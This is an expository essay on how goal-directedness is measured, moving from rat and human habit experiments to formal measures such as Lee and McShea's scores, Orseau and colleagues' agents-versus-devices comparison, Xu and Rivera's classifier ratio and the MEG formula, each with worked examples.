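The classic experiment on contingency is by Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, who trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. The schedule treated each second separately, with one probability of water if the rat pressed and another if it didn't. The difference between these probabilities is a standard measure of contingency, ΔP:

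ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

All the rats began with a high positive ΔP. Hammond then moved them to lower, zero or negative values, and their pressing declined. At zero, a press still produced water as often as before, but not pressing now produced it equally often. The rats therefore can't have pressed less merely because pressing no longer produced water.

Perez and Dickinson point out another possible cause. Free rewards take time to consume, which leaves less time for pressing. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in a 1998 experiment. Each press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a certain food, and each second without a press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing free food. For some rats, the free food was the same kind they were earning, so pressing made no difference to what they got. For others, it was a different kind, so pressing still affected which food they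 ate. The second group pressed more, even though free food interrupted both groups.

### Which test varies the means?

In the terms of the causal test, contingency degradation changes the mechanism variable that links an action to its outcome, as the ice did for the mouse. Devaluation changes only how much the outcome is worth, so it can show what an action was for, but not whether the animal would use other means to get the outcome. If the bather with the fixed card puts it away when they no longer want a shower, they pass a devaluation test, but they would still turn the tap the wrong way if a plumber swapped the pipes.

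Only contingency degradation directly tests whether the means vary, and it does so better when ΔP is negative than when it is zero. When ΔP is zero, no action brings the rat more water than any other, so a rat that stops pressing saves effort but hasn't found a better means. When ΔP is negative, leaving the lever alone brings more water than pressing it. This is much closer to swapping the pipes, because the rat now gets more water by doing the opposite of what worked before.

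Devaluation can reveal a habit that degradation misses. Rewards keep arriving during a degradation test, so an animal that repeats whatever it was doing before the last reward would gradually press less once waiting brought more reward. It would satisfy the third reading, which concerns only behaviour, as the bather with the longer card does. But it would fail Adams and Dickinson's test, because no pellets arrived during that test to change its habit.

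### How well the tests work in people

Both tests easily detect goal-directed behaviour in humans, but it is difficult to show that anyone has a habit. In 2009 Tricomi and others reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits experimentally, and two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of longer training. In those replications most participants hardly cut back even after one day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task produces habits very quickly.

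Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, so they replaced food with money. In their experiment, 107 students pressed keys to earn gold or diamonds, which were worth the same, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. Two-thirds clearly cut back on the costly one: 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. Longer training went with more sensitivity to the change in value. People who rated the costly outcome as less pleasant, relative to the other, tended to adjust more (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar but weaker correlations when they reanalysed the two snack replications.

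Contingency degradation has run into the same problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people pressed keys for coins. In training, pressing brought coins 60 per cent of the time and not pressing never did. In the test, pressing still brought coins 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing brought them 90 per cent of the time, so ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3. Each person practised one response about four times as much as another. The table gives the proportion of seconds in which they pressed.

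| Experiment | People | Less-practised response, training → test | More-practised response, training → test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 0.88 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.38 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.92 → 0.62 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91 → 0.38 | 0.91 → 0.40 |

Extra practice made almost no difference. The drop was smaller in the second experiment, probably because participants in the other two had already encountered a reversed contingency on the first day, with a third response.

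Some people kept pressing, but they also tended to think that pressing still worked. They resemble the mouse that doesn't know about the ice, so their persistence is weak evidence about whether they were pursuing coins. In both tests, adapting is fairly good evidence of a goal, but failing to adapt is weak evidence of a habit unless the experimenter checks what each person believed and wanted.

The size of the change matters too. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi et al., 2019) found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed a key more than healthy people when pressing had a weaker effect, although both groups judged the effect equally well. This looks like habit, but Molinero and colleagues object that most of the extra pressing happened when ΔP was low but still positive. If pressing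 has no downside, it is then still the best policy, just as choosing right was still best for the mouse on slightly slippery ice.

Habits do appear when people have to hurry. Molinero and colleagues cite an experiment by Hardwick and others in which participants learned new responses to familiar cues. They made more habitual errors when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. The same person can therefore pass or fail a test depending on how much time it allows.

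### Scoring a path

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) record the paths organisms follow towards a known goal and compute two scores, *persistence* and *plasticity*. The scores are named after properties in the older accounts of Braithwaite and Nagel.

Persistence is how much more often than chance an organism moves towards the goal. Lee and McShea compute it in four steps:

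1. Divide the space into regions where conditions are roughly uniform.
2. In each region, count all the moves (*N*) and the moves that end closer to the goal (*G*).
3. Work out *R*, the probability that a random move would end closer. On an open line this is ½, but walls and corners change it.
4. Calculate *P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*).

If *R* is ½ and 60 of 100 moves are towards the goal, persistence is 0.2. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and 1 means every move is towards the goal.

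To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea record how far from the goal each run starts and how long its path is. They group runs with similar starting distances, take the median path length in each group, and fit a straight line to the medians. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the slope of the line. An organism that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1, so its plasticity is 1. Wandering makes the slope steeper, which lowers the score.

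Lee and McShea first applied the scores to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where a chemical attractant became more concentrated towards one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble into a random new direction, and their straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel, then repeated the calculation with a second line nearer the high-concentration end.

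Their other subject was a person who searched for a hidden heat source under a metal plate with one finger, moving along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the heat at an average distance of about four grid units. Between three and four units away, 85 of 120 moves brought the finger closer to the source. With *R* at 0.44, this gives a persistence of 0.48.

| Subject | Persistence | Slope | Plasticity |
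| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacteria, first goal line | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| Bacteria, second goal line | as above | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| Person | 0.09 to 0.48 within 12 units of the heat | 5.67 | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components, because the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had high persistence and low plasticity. They warn against comparing the two species directly because the set-ups were so different.

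The bacteria's high plasticity is suspicious, though. If all moves were equally long, a swimmer with a persistence of 0.045 would get closer to the line by only 0.045 of a move's length per move, so its path would average about 22 times its starting distance from the line. The median would be lower, but probably nowhere near as low as 1.4 times. Lee and McShea could include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which favours short paths. They acknowledge this but expect little bias in the slope. I would guess the bias is large and causes much of the apparent independence.

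The person's score has the opposite problem, because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but counted steps along the grid. A source three squares across and four up is five units away but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would score below 1. Persistence was about 0.25 even at ten to twelve units, where the person was usually too far away to feel any heat. Lee and McShea attribute this to the person turning away from the edges of the plate to explore new ground.

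### What the paths leave out

Plasticity corresponds only partly to variation with circumstances, because it reflects how efficiently an organism arrives from different distances. An organism could score well without ever changing its route.

Persistence is meant to measure recovery from disturbance, but researchers can compute it without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea hold that the nature of the perturbation doesn't matter, so they treat persistence as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. This penalises detours. While James's frog swims down to get out from under the jar, every move takes it further from the surface, so with *R* at ½ its persistence is −1. Lee and McShea would interpret a negative score as random movement. A marble rolling straight to the bottom of a bowl of syrup would get the maximum on both scores. They could avoid the frog's negative score by measuring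 distance along the shortest open route, if they knew where the barriers were. The marble is less of a problem for them, because they designed the scores to compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not to decide which systems are.

Neither score measures sensitivity to the effects of one's actions. Both require the organism's relation to its surroundings to stay stable, and Lee and McShea say the results are meaningless if conditions change sharply during a path. A test of the third reading would have to make such a change. If the person were steering a heat sensor with a joystick and someone reversed the controls, the person would probably notice after a few moves and adapt, but no record of earlier paths could show this. For the bacteria, an experimenter might raise the concentration whenever one tumbled and lower it whenever it swam straight. Tumbling would then be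 the best way to reach a high concentration, but a bacterium that followed its usual rule would respond to each rise by swimming straight for longer, which would lower the concentration again.

Recorded paths also can't distinguish between two goals in the same place. The *E. coli* in the channel climbed towards an attractant that they cannot metabolise. Where an attractant and food occur together, the same paths would fit either goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that organisms commonly respond to markers of what matters to them rather than to the thing itself. Blood platelets, for example, have no receptors for injury, but respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged vessel exposes. Testing which of the two a platelet responds to requires presenting the sequence without the wound.

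Hill and colleagues also hold that goal-directed actions, by nature, can succeed or be mistaken. A clot that blocks a healthy artery is a mistake, however reliably the platelets formed it. Lee and McShea's scores can't detect this kind of mistake, because the person computing them must choose the goal beforehand. If the chosen goal is the attractant, a bacterium that reaches it counts as successful, even though there is nothing there to eat.

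## Is the system better described by a goal or by a rule?

Lee and McShea have to choose a goal before they can score a path. Another approach is to try many goals and check whether any helps predict what the system does. This idea underlies most optimality-based measures and draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what an object will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from what the object is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the object will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought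 to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This prediction may be rough. For example, a chess player can seldom predict the opponent's exact move, but can treat most legal moves as unlikely because perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable.

Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable when treated as a rational agent that has them. Anyone can try this strategy on a system, but whether it works is a matter of fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they saw only the movements, they would miss that the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares of General Motors with countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords. This comes close to the means-variability condition, since the order stays constant while the movements vary.

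### Any behaviour maximises something

Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance can treat even a lectern as a rational agent. If the lectern in his lecture room believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would rationally stay put, which is what it does. But he argued that this description adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

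The same trick works for any behaviour. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function might be 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded that maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* summarises his argument.

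A utility function also predicts no behaviour without an assumption about how well the system pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a utility function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any utility function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer who knows the person's policy π exactly must find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every utility function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the utility function is. For example, someone who loses every game of chess could be trying to win and playing terribly, or
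 trying to lose and doing so with great skill.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to help, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and point to three absurd pairs that all produce π:

- The planner always produces π, and the utility function is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate utility, and the utility function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. This is the twitching creature again.
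- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate utility, and the utility function is the negative of the previous one.

Any correct pair yields π, and a short program can turn π into any of these three. In a reasonable programming language, each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utility function also takes little extra code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

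Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones. Their reason is that an accurate account of human bias would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposites doesn't depend on that claim.

Watching the system in more environments wouldn't remove the ambiguity either, so it affects intervention-based measures too. The causal test avoids it only by assuming that agents maximise their utility. The problem is less serious for measuring goal-directedness than for working out what people want, because the means-variability condition concerns the ends a system reaches. A mouse that tried ineptly to avoid cheese would still keep ending up with it. A measure can therefore assume fair competence and test the resulting predictions.

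A measure based on utility functions has to limit which ones count. MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. A third option is to compare goal-based explanations with a different type of explanation.

### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls a system a *device* when it is described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when it is described by a utility function that it pursues. Any system can be described either way, so the paper compares how probable each description makes the system's observed behaviour.

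Let *x* be the sequence of inputs and *y* the sequence of actions. Each possible device *d* gives the actions some probability, and so does each possible goal *u*, through the policy π*ᵤ* of an agent that pursues it. Orseau and colleagues average each set, using weights *w* that express how plausible each member was beforehand:

M_device = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_agent = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

They start with even odds between the two types of explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives:

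P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Their agents make mistakes. At each step an agent picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues don't fix this error rate, but average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are *A* possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the system takes the best one in *k* out of *T* steps. The average then works out as:

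π_u = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × 1/(A − 1)^(T − k)

Here C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. A system that makes no errors gets 1/(*T* + 1), and errors reduce the figure steeply.

In theory, the devices could include every computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. But some of those programs contain a planner, so the device description of an agent is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that planner, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. Agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The balance between the two explanations therefore depends partly on which penalties are chosen.

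### The grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A system moves one square at a time in any of four directions. They considered only four goals, one for reaching each balloon, and gave each a weight of ¼.

The devices respond to two things: what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and the device's own last move. This makes 24 contexts. In each context, the device has some set of probabilities for the four moves, and the calculation averages over all such sets. If the system is in a context *T* times and makes the four moves *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* times, the context contributes:

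3! × a! b! c! d! / (T + 3)!

Multiplying the contributions of all the contexts gives M_device.

The table shows the results for six paths. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each explanation gives to the path, so a lower loss means a better explanation.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Probability of "agent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
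| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Most of these verdicts match common sense. The path to the blue balloon is nearly twice as long as it needs to be, but the balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it at all is strong evidence of a goal. For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Without goal changes, the agent loss was 92.14, and the device explanation would have scored much better.

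The probabilities compare the two explanations but do not measure how well either one fits. For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device, but only because the device explanation has a slightly lower loss than the other. Guessing each move with probability ¼ would do better than both, with a loss of about 138.6.

The verdict on the wall-follower depends on which goals are considered. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem to want to avoid walls, but argue that a simple rule makes that description unnecessary. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals they tested, so the calculation shows only that the system wasn't heading for a balloon. The agents also plan with a full map of the grid, while the devices respond only to the square in front of them and their last move. Part of the evidence for a goal may therefore be evidence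 that the system can see further than one square.

### A toy that goes straight ahead

Suppose a toy is facing right in a large open room, with the red balloon some way ahead in the same row. The toy moves right ten times. Before each move, the square ahead is empty and the toy's last move was to the right, so all ten moves belong to one context. Each is also the only best move towards the red balloon.

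For the goal of reaching the red balloon, *T* and *k* are both 10, so the probability of the path is 1/11. This goal has a weight of ¼, which gives the agent explanation at least 1/44. The other three goals can only add to this. For the devices, the probability is 3! × 10!/13!, or 6/1716, which is 1/286. The result is:

P(agent) ≥ (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

A clockwork toy that can only go forward would produce the same ten moves, so they don't show that the system would turn if someone moved the balloon. After a hundred identical moves, the probability of "agent" would be at least 0.998, but the moves still wouldn't show whether the system would turn.

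The figure is high because the two explanations spread their probability differently. The agent formula gives a lot of weight to systems that nearly always take the best action, while the device formula averages over every possible mix of four moves, most of which are far from always making the same move. Orseau and colleagues also describe a device as a fixed table of moves with occasional errors. Using such tables, with the same average over error rates, would make the device probability about 1/44 as well. The odds would then be roughly even, unless another balloon lay in the toy's path.

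Moving the balloon is far more informative. Suppose someone puts the red balloon well behind the toy after its tenth move and watches ten more. If the toy keeps moving right, half its moves are now errors, and the probability of "agent" drops well below one in a thousand, provided no other balloon lies straight ahead. If it turns round and heads for the balloon, the agent explanation gives the whole path a probability of at least 1/84. The device explanation must now cover two contexts, since the toy's last move has changed, and gives the path a probability of 1/4004 × 1/220, or about one in 881,000, so the probability of "agent" rises above 0.9999.

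The same formulas therefore distinguish the two toys once the test distribution includes a change that the toys respond to differently. Moving the balloon tests only whether the toy reaches the same end in different circumstances. Testing whether the toy is sensitive to the effects of its actions requires reversing its controls.

### Short descriptions and lucky accidents

Kenton and colleagues interpret this approach in terms of compression. If a system has a goal, stating the goal should be a shorter way to describe its behaviour. One of their two criticisms is that this can't work when a system has only a few possible behaviours. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, one binary digit already describes the choice completely, and no goal could make the description shorter.

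A supporter of Orseau and colleagues could reply that a single choice is poor evidence, so the probability ought to stay near one half, and that watching the mouse in more situations would provide more evidence. A table of left-or-right choices for a hundred unrelated situations needs about a hundred bits, while the description of the goal stays the same length. But this reply works only if no short rule gives the same choices as the table. The mouse on the ice could follow the rule "go right if *p* and *q* are on the same side of ½", which is hardly longer than "get the cheese".

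Orseau and colleagues accept that some simple systems, such as the thermostat, are borderline cases. They expect the comparison to be clearer for systems like the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network as a device would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas describing it by its goal of winning takes only a few words. Compression is therefore most useful for complicated systems, while the causal test works better for simple ones.

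The other criticism is that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident, like the rock that blocks the pipe. The clockwork toy shows that this criticism is correct for a single uneventful path. One reply is to require that no simple rule do equally well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure of this type by Vanessa Kosoy. Roughly, for each utility function, it takes the length of the shortest policy that achieves at least as much utility as the system does and subtracts the length of the utility function. The score is the largest such difference. "Always go right" is a very short policy, so the clockwork toy would score almost nothing. The measure is impractical to calculate because it requires a search through all utility functions.

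Dennett's own account offers another reply, because it concerns how a system behaves under varied conditions, not just along a single recorded path. He described the patterns in human affairs as absorbing physical disturbances and variations. He also imagined giving a thermostat more ways to sense the temperature and more ways to act on it, until it would respond appropriately in changed surroundings. Behaviour that fits a goal only by accident stops fitting it under that sort of variation. Orseau and colleagues' formulas can account for this only if they are given behaviour from the changed surroundings, and their experiments didn't move the balloons.

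### Good for many goals

Xu and Rivera propose a measure that a computer can estimate more easily. They score a whole policy, with an action for every state the system could be in, so the score also covers states that a recorded path might never reach. Their question is how much more often the policy would turn up if someone picked goals at random than if someone picked actions at random. They compare three ways of generating policies:

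- *Uniform policy sampling* picks a random action for each state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* attaches a random reward between −1 and 1 to every state, or to every move between states, and then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but leaves most or many of the rewards at about zero. Xu and Rivera treat a goal with few rewards as a simple one, and expect it to favour policies that look far ahead.

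The goal-directedness *G* of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example:

G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling)

To estimate *G*, Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by reward sampling and by choosing actions at random, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *P* that a policy came from reward sampling, then *G* is *P*/(1 − *P*). Orseau and colleagues calculate the odds of agent against device in the same way, but here the alternative to a goal is a random list of actions. A high *G* therefore shows that a policy isn't random, but not that a goal describes it better than a simple rule does.

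Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and two buttons, one for moving to the other room and one for staying. There are four possible policies, so each has a probability of ¼ under uniform policy sampling. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "End up in A" and "end up in B" therefore each have a probability of ½ under reward sampling and a *G* of 2. "Always stay" and "always move" have a *G* of 0, because they are optimal only if the two rewards are equal.

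Dennett's lectern would follow the rule "always stay", so the measure correctly gives it a score of zero here. But if the rewards belong to moves instead of rooms, some reward functions favor staying in either room, and the lectern's score is no longer zero. Triviality returns to some degree when utility depends on the system's actions as well as where it ends up.

The example also shows that a system can fail to adapt without its *G* falling. Suppose a system follows the policy for ending up in B, and someone swaps the two buttons. If it keeps pressing the same button in each room, it now ends up in A. Its *G* is still 2, because going to A and staying there is optimal for half of all reward functions. The bather with the fixed card makes the same mistake. Calculating a score separately for each environment wouldn't reveal it. One would have to check whether the policy serves the same goal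 before and after the swap.

### What the classifiers learned

In their simplest experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. They gave half of them optimal policies and half random ones, then trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, which optimal policies did less often. The next most useful was how many other states were directly reachable from those the policy visited, and this number was higher for optimal policies.

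The method worked less well when Xu and Rivera tried to distinguish sparse goals from dense ones, because their classifiers and features weren't good enough. In environments with random links between states, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which makes them hard to tell from random ones. So the score depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the policy.

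Xu and Rivera then used a standard test environment in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 policies on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, and a classifier learned to separate them well. But it rated policies trained on the real taxi task as dense, even though most of the reward in that task comes from a single successful drop-off. The ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera damaged some of these policies by changing 70 to 80 of their 500 actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is, and called the results inconclusive.

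The last experiment trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every *token* (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to tell these copies apart. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems by how sparse their feedback was, from one token per text (the most sparse) to every token (the least).

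This is evidence that the density of feedback detectably changes a model, but it provides little evidence about goals. All the copies were learning to predict the same sort of text, and giving a model feedback on fewer tokens doesn't give it a simpler or more distant goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned quirks of the training process, and that there is no agreed set of goal-directed systems to test the classifiers against.

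## Measuring how well a utility function predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as a measure to replace the causal test's yes-or-no result. MEG can be calculated directly from a formula, whereas Xu and Rivera had to train a classifier to estimate their ratio. In keeping with Dennett's account, a system's MEG for a given utility function is how much better than chance someone could predict its choices by assuming that it pursues that function.

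Predicting behaviour from a utility function requires an assumption about how competent the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume an agent that usually picks a best action and errs at some unknown rate. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could reach and assume as little as possible beyond that.

### From a utility function to a prediction

Their example is the mouse that sees which side the cheese is on (left and right are equally likely) and can move either towards it or away from it. The calculation has five steps:

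1. Choose a variable that may be a decision and a target variable that the system may care about. Here, the decision is the mouse's move and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function over the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
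5. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

"Most random" in the third step means having the highest *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty that is greatest when all options are equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended choosing the highest-entropy distribution that fits what one knows, because any other choice adds an assumption. Here the only constraint is a level of utility, so the resulting policy achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible.

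In the fourth step, a policy's accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the system took. Perfect prediction scores 0, and worse predictions have lower, negative scores. The whole calculation is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|D| ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, and π* ranges over the policies from the third step. The sum is over all the decisions. Pa_D is the information available at decision *D*, and |*D*| is the number of options. E_π is an average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π. All logarithms are natural.

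For a single decision, the policies from the third step all have the same form, called *soft-optimal*:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β rises, the policy favours better options more heavily, and at infinity it chooses only the best. When β is negative, it favours worse options. Searching over levels of success therefore means searching over values of β.

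### A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A soft-optimal mouse does so with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when β is log 2, or about 0.69, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. (In their notation, MacDermott and colleagues label this policy with 0.8, but that is the chance of getting the cheese, not the utility.)

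The accuracy of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect, and MEG is 0.69. The table also gives MEG for some other mice, calculated in the same way.

| Heads for the cheese | Best β | Average utility | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
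| 20% | −0.69 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 100% | ∞ | 1 | 0.69 |

The 80 per cent mouse scores 0.19, little more than a quarter of the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and this evidence adds up over repeated runs. A score of 0.19 multiplies the odds of the goal-directed policy by about 1.2 per run on average, so 20 runs would typically favour it by about 47 to 1.

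Under this formula, two systems with the same average utility get the same MEG for that utility function, however differently they behave. This is because the logarithm of the probability a soft-optimal policy gives an action is β times the action's expected utility, minus a term that doesn't depend on the action. Each soft-optimal policy's average accuracy in predicting a system therefore depends only on the system's average utility. Suppose a mouse always gets cheese that is on the right but goes for cheese on the left only 60 per cent of the time. It also succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so it gets the same score of 0.19. Someone who knew about its bias could predict it much better, beating chance by 0.36. MEG doesn't count this extra predictability because wanting cheese doesn't explain it.

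For a known utility function, MEG measures success. It is zero when the system achieves the same average utility as random behaviour, and it grows as the system does better or worse than that.

### What the formula guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they think any such measure should have. The first is that multiplying a utility function by a nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. Utilities have no natural unit, so a mouse shouldn't count as more goal-directed because someone awards it 2 points for cheese instead of 1. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the predicted policy stays the same.

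An older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property when researchers use it with a known utility function. MacDermott and colleagues adapted MEG from this method, which was designed to infer goals from behaviour. With β fixed at 1, its accuracy for a mouse that always gets the cheese is −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018, although the mouse behaves the same way. For the 80 per cent mouse, the same doubling lowers accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing.

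MEG ranges from 0, for a system that chooses at random, to the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision, for a system that follows the only optimal policy. One choice between two options allows at most 0.69, and ten such choices allow 6.93. Raw scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable, because a higher score in a bigger task may reflect only that there were more opportunities to show a goal.

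The third property is that a system scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

The first property also allows multiplying a utility function by a negative number, which reverses its ranking of outcomes. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore gets the same 0.19 as one that seeks it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely to be one as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest a signed version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than random. The signed version seems better for testing whether a system pursues a particular goal.

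### When nobody knows the goal

We often suspect that a system is influencing something but don't know what it is aiming for. For example, a recommendation system may be changing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose only the target variables and take the highest MEG score across all utility functions over them.

If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, we need to consider only three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. But the same animal can score very differently on different targets. If the target is the square where the mouse ends up, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores zero, because it finishes on each side equally often. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for its final square and zero for cheese.

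Targets can also include things the system doesn't control. Suppose a dog fetches a ball or a stick, whichever its owner names, and the owner names each half the time. If the target is only the object fetched, the dog scores zero because it has no overall preference. If the target also includes the command, the utility function can favour fetching the named object, and the dog scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in the target for systems that take on goals when told to.

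The target should include only the effects of the system's actions, not the actions themselves. Otherwise, a utility function could reward the system for doing whatever it does, as with the twitching creature. Given a flexible enough class of utility functions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation would then get the maximum score. Suppose a system starts equally often in each of the two rooms from Xu and Rivera's example. If it always stays put, or always moves, it spends half its time in each room, just as a random system does. Its MEG is therefore zero for every utility function over rooms, in agreement with Xu and Rivera. A system that goes to room A and remains there gets the maximum MEG.

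The same restriction explains why MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would be uninformative, since the text is its action. But the restriction only helps if the target is chosen well. A detailed record of everything an action changes can serve as a record of the action, and a utility function over that record could again fit almost any behaviour.

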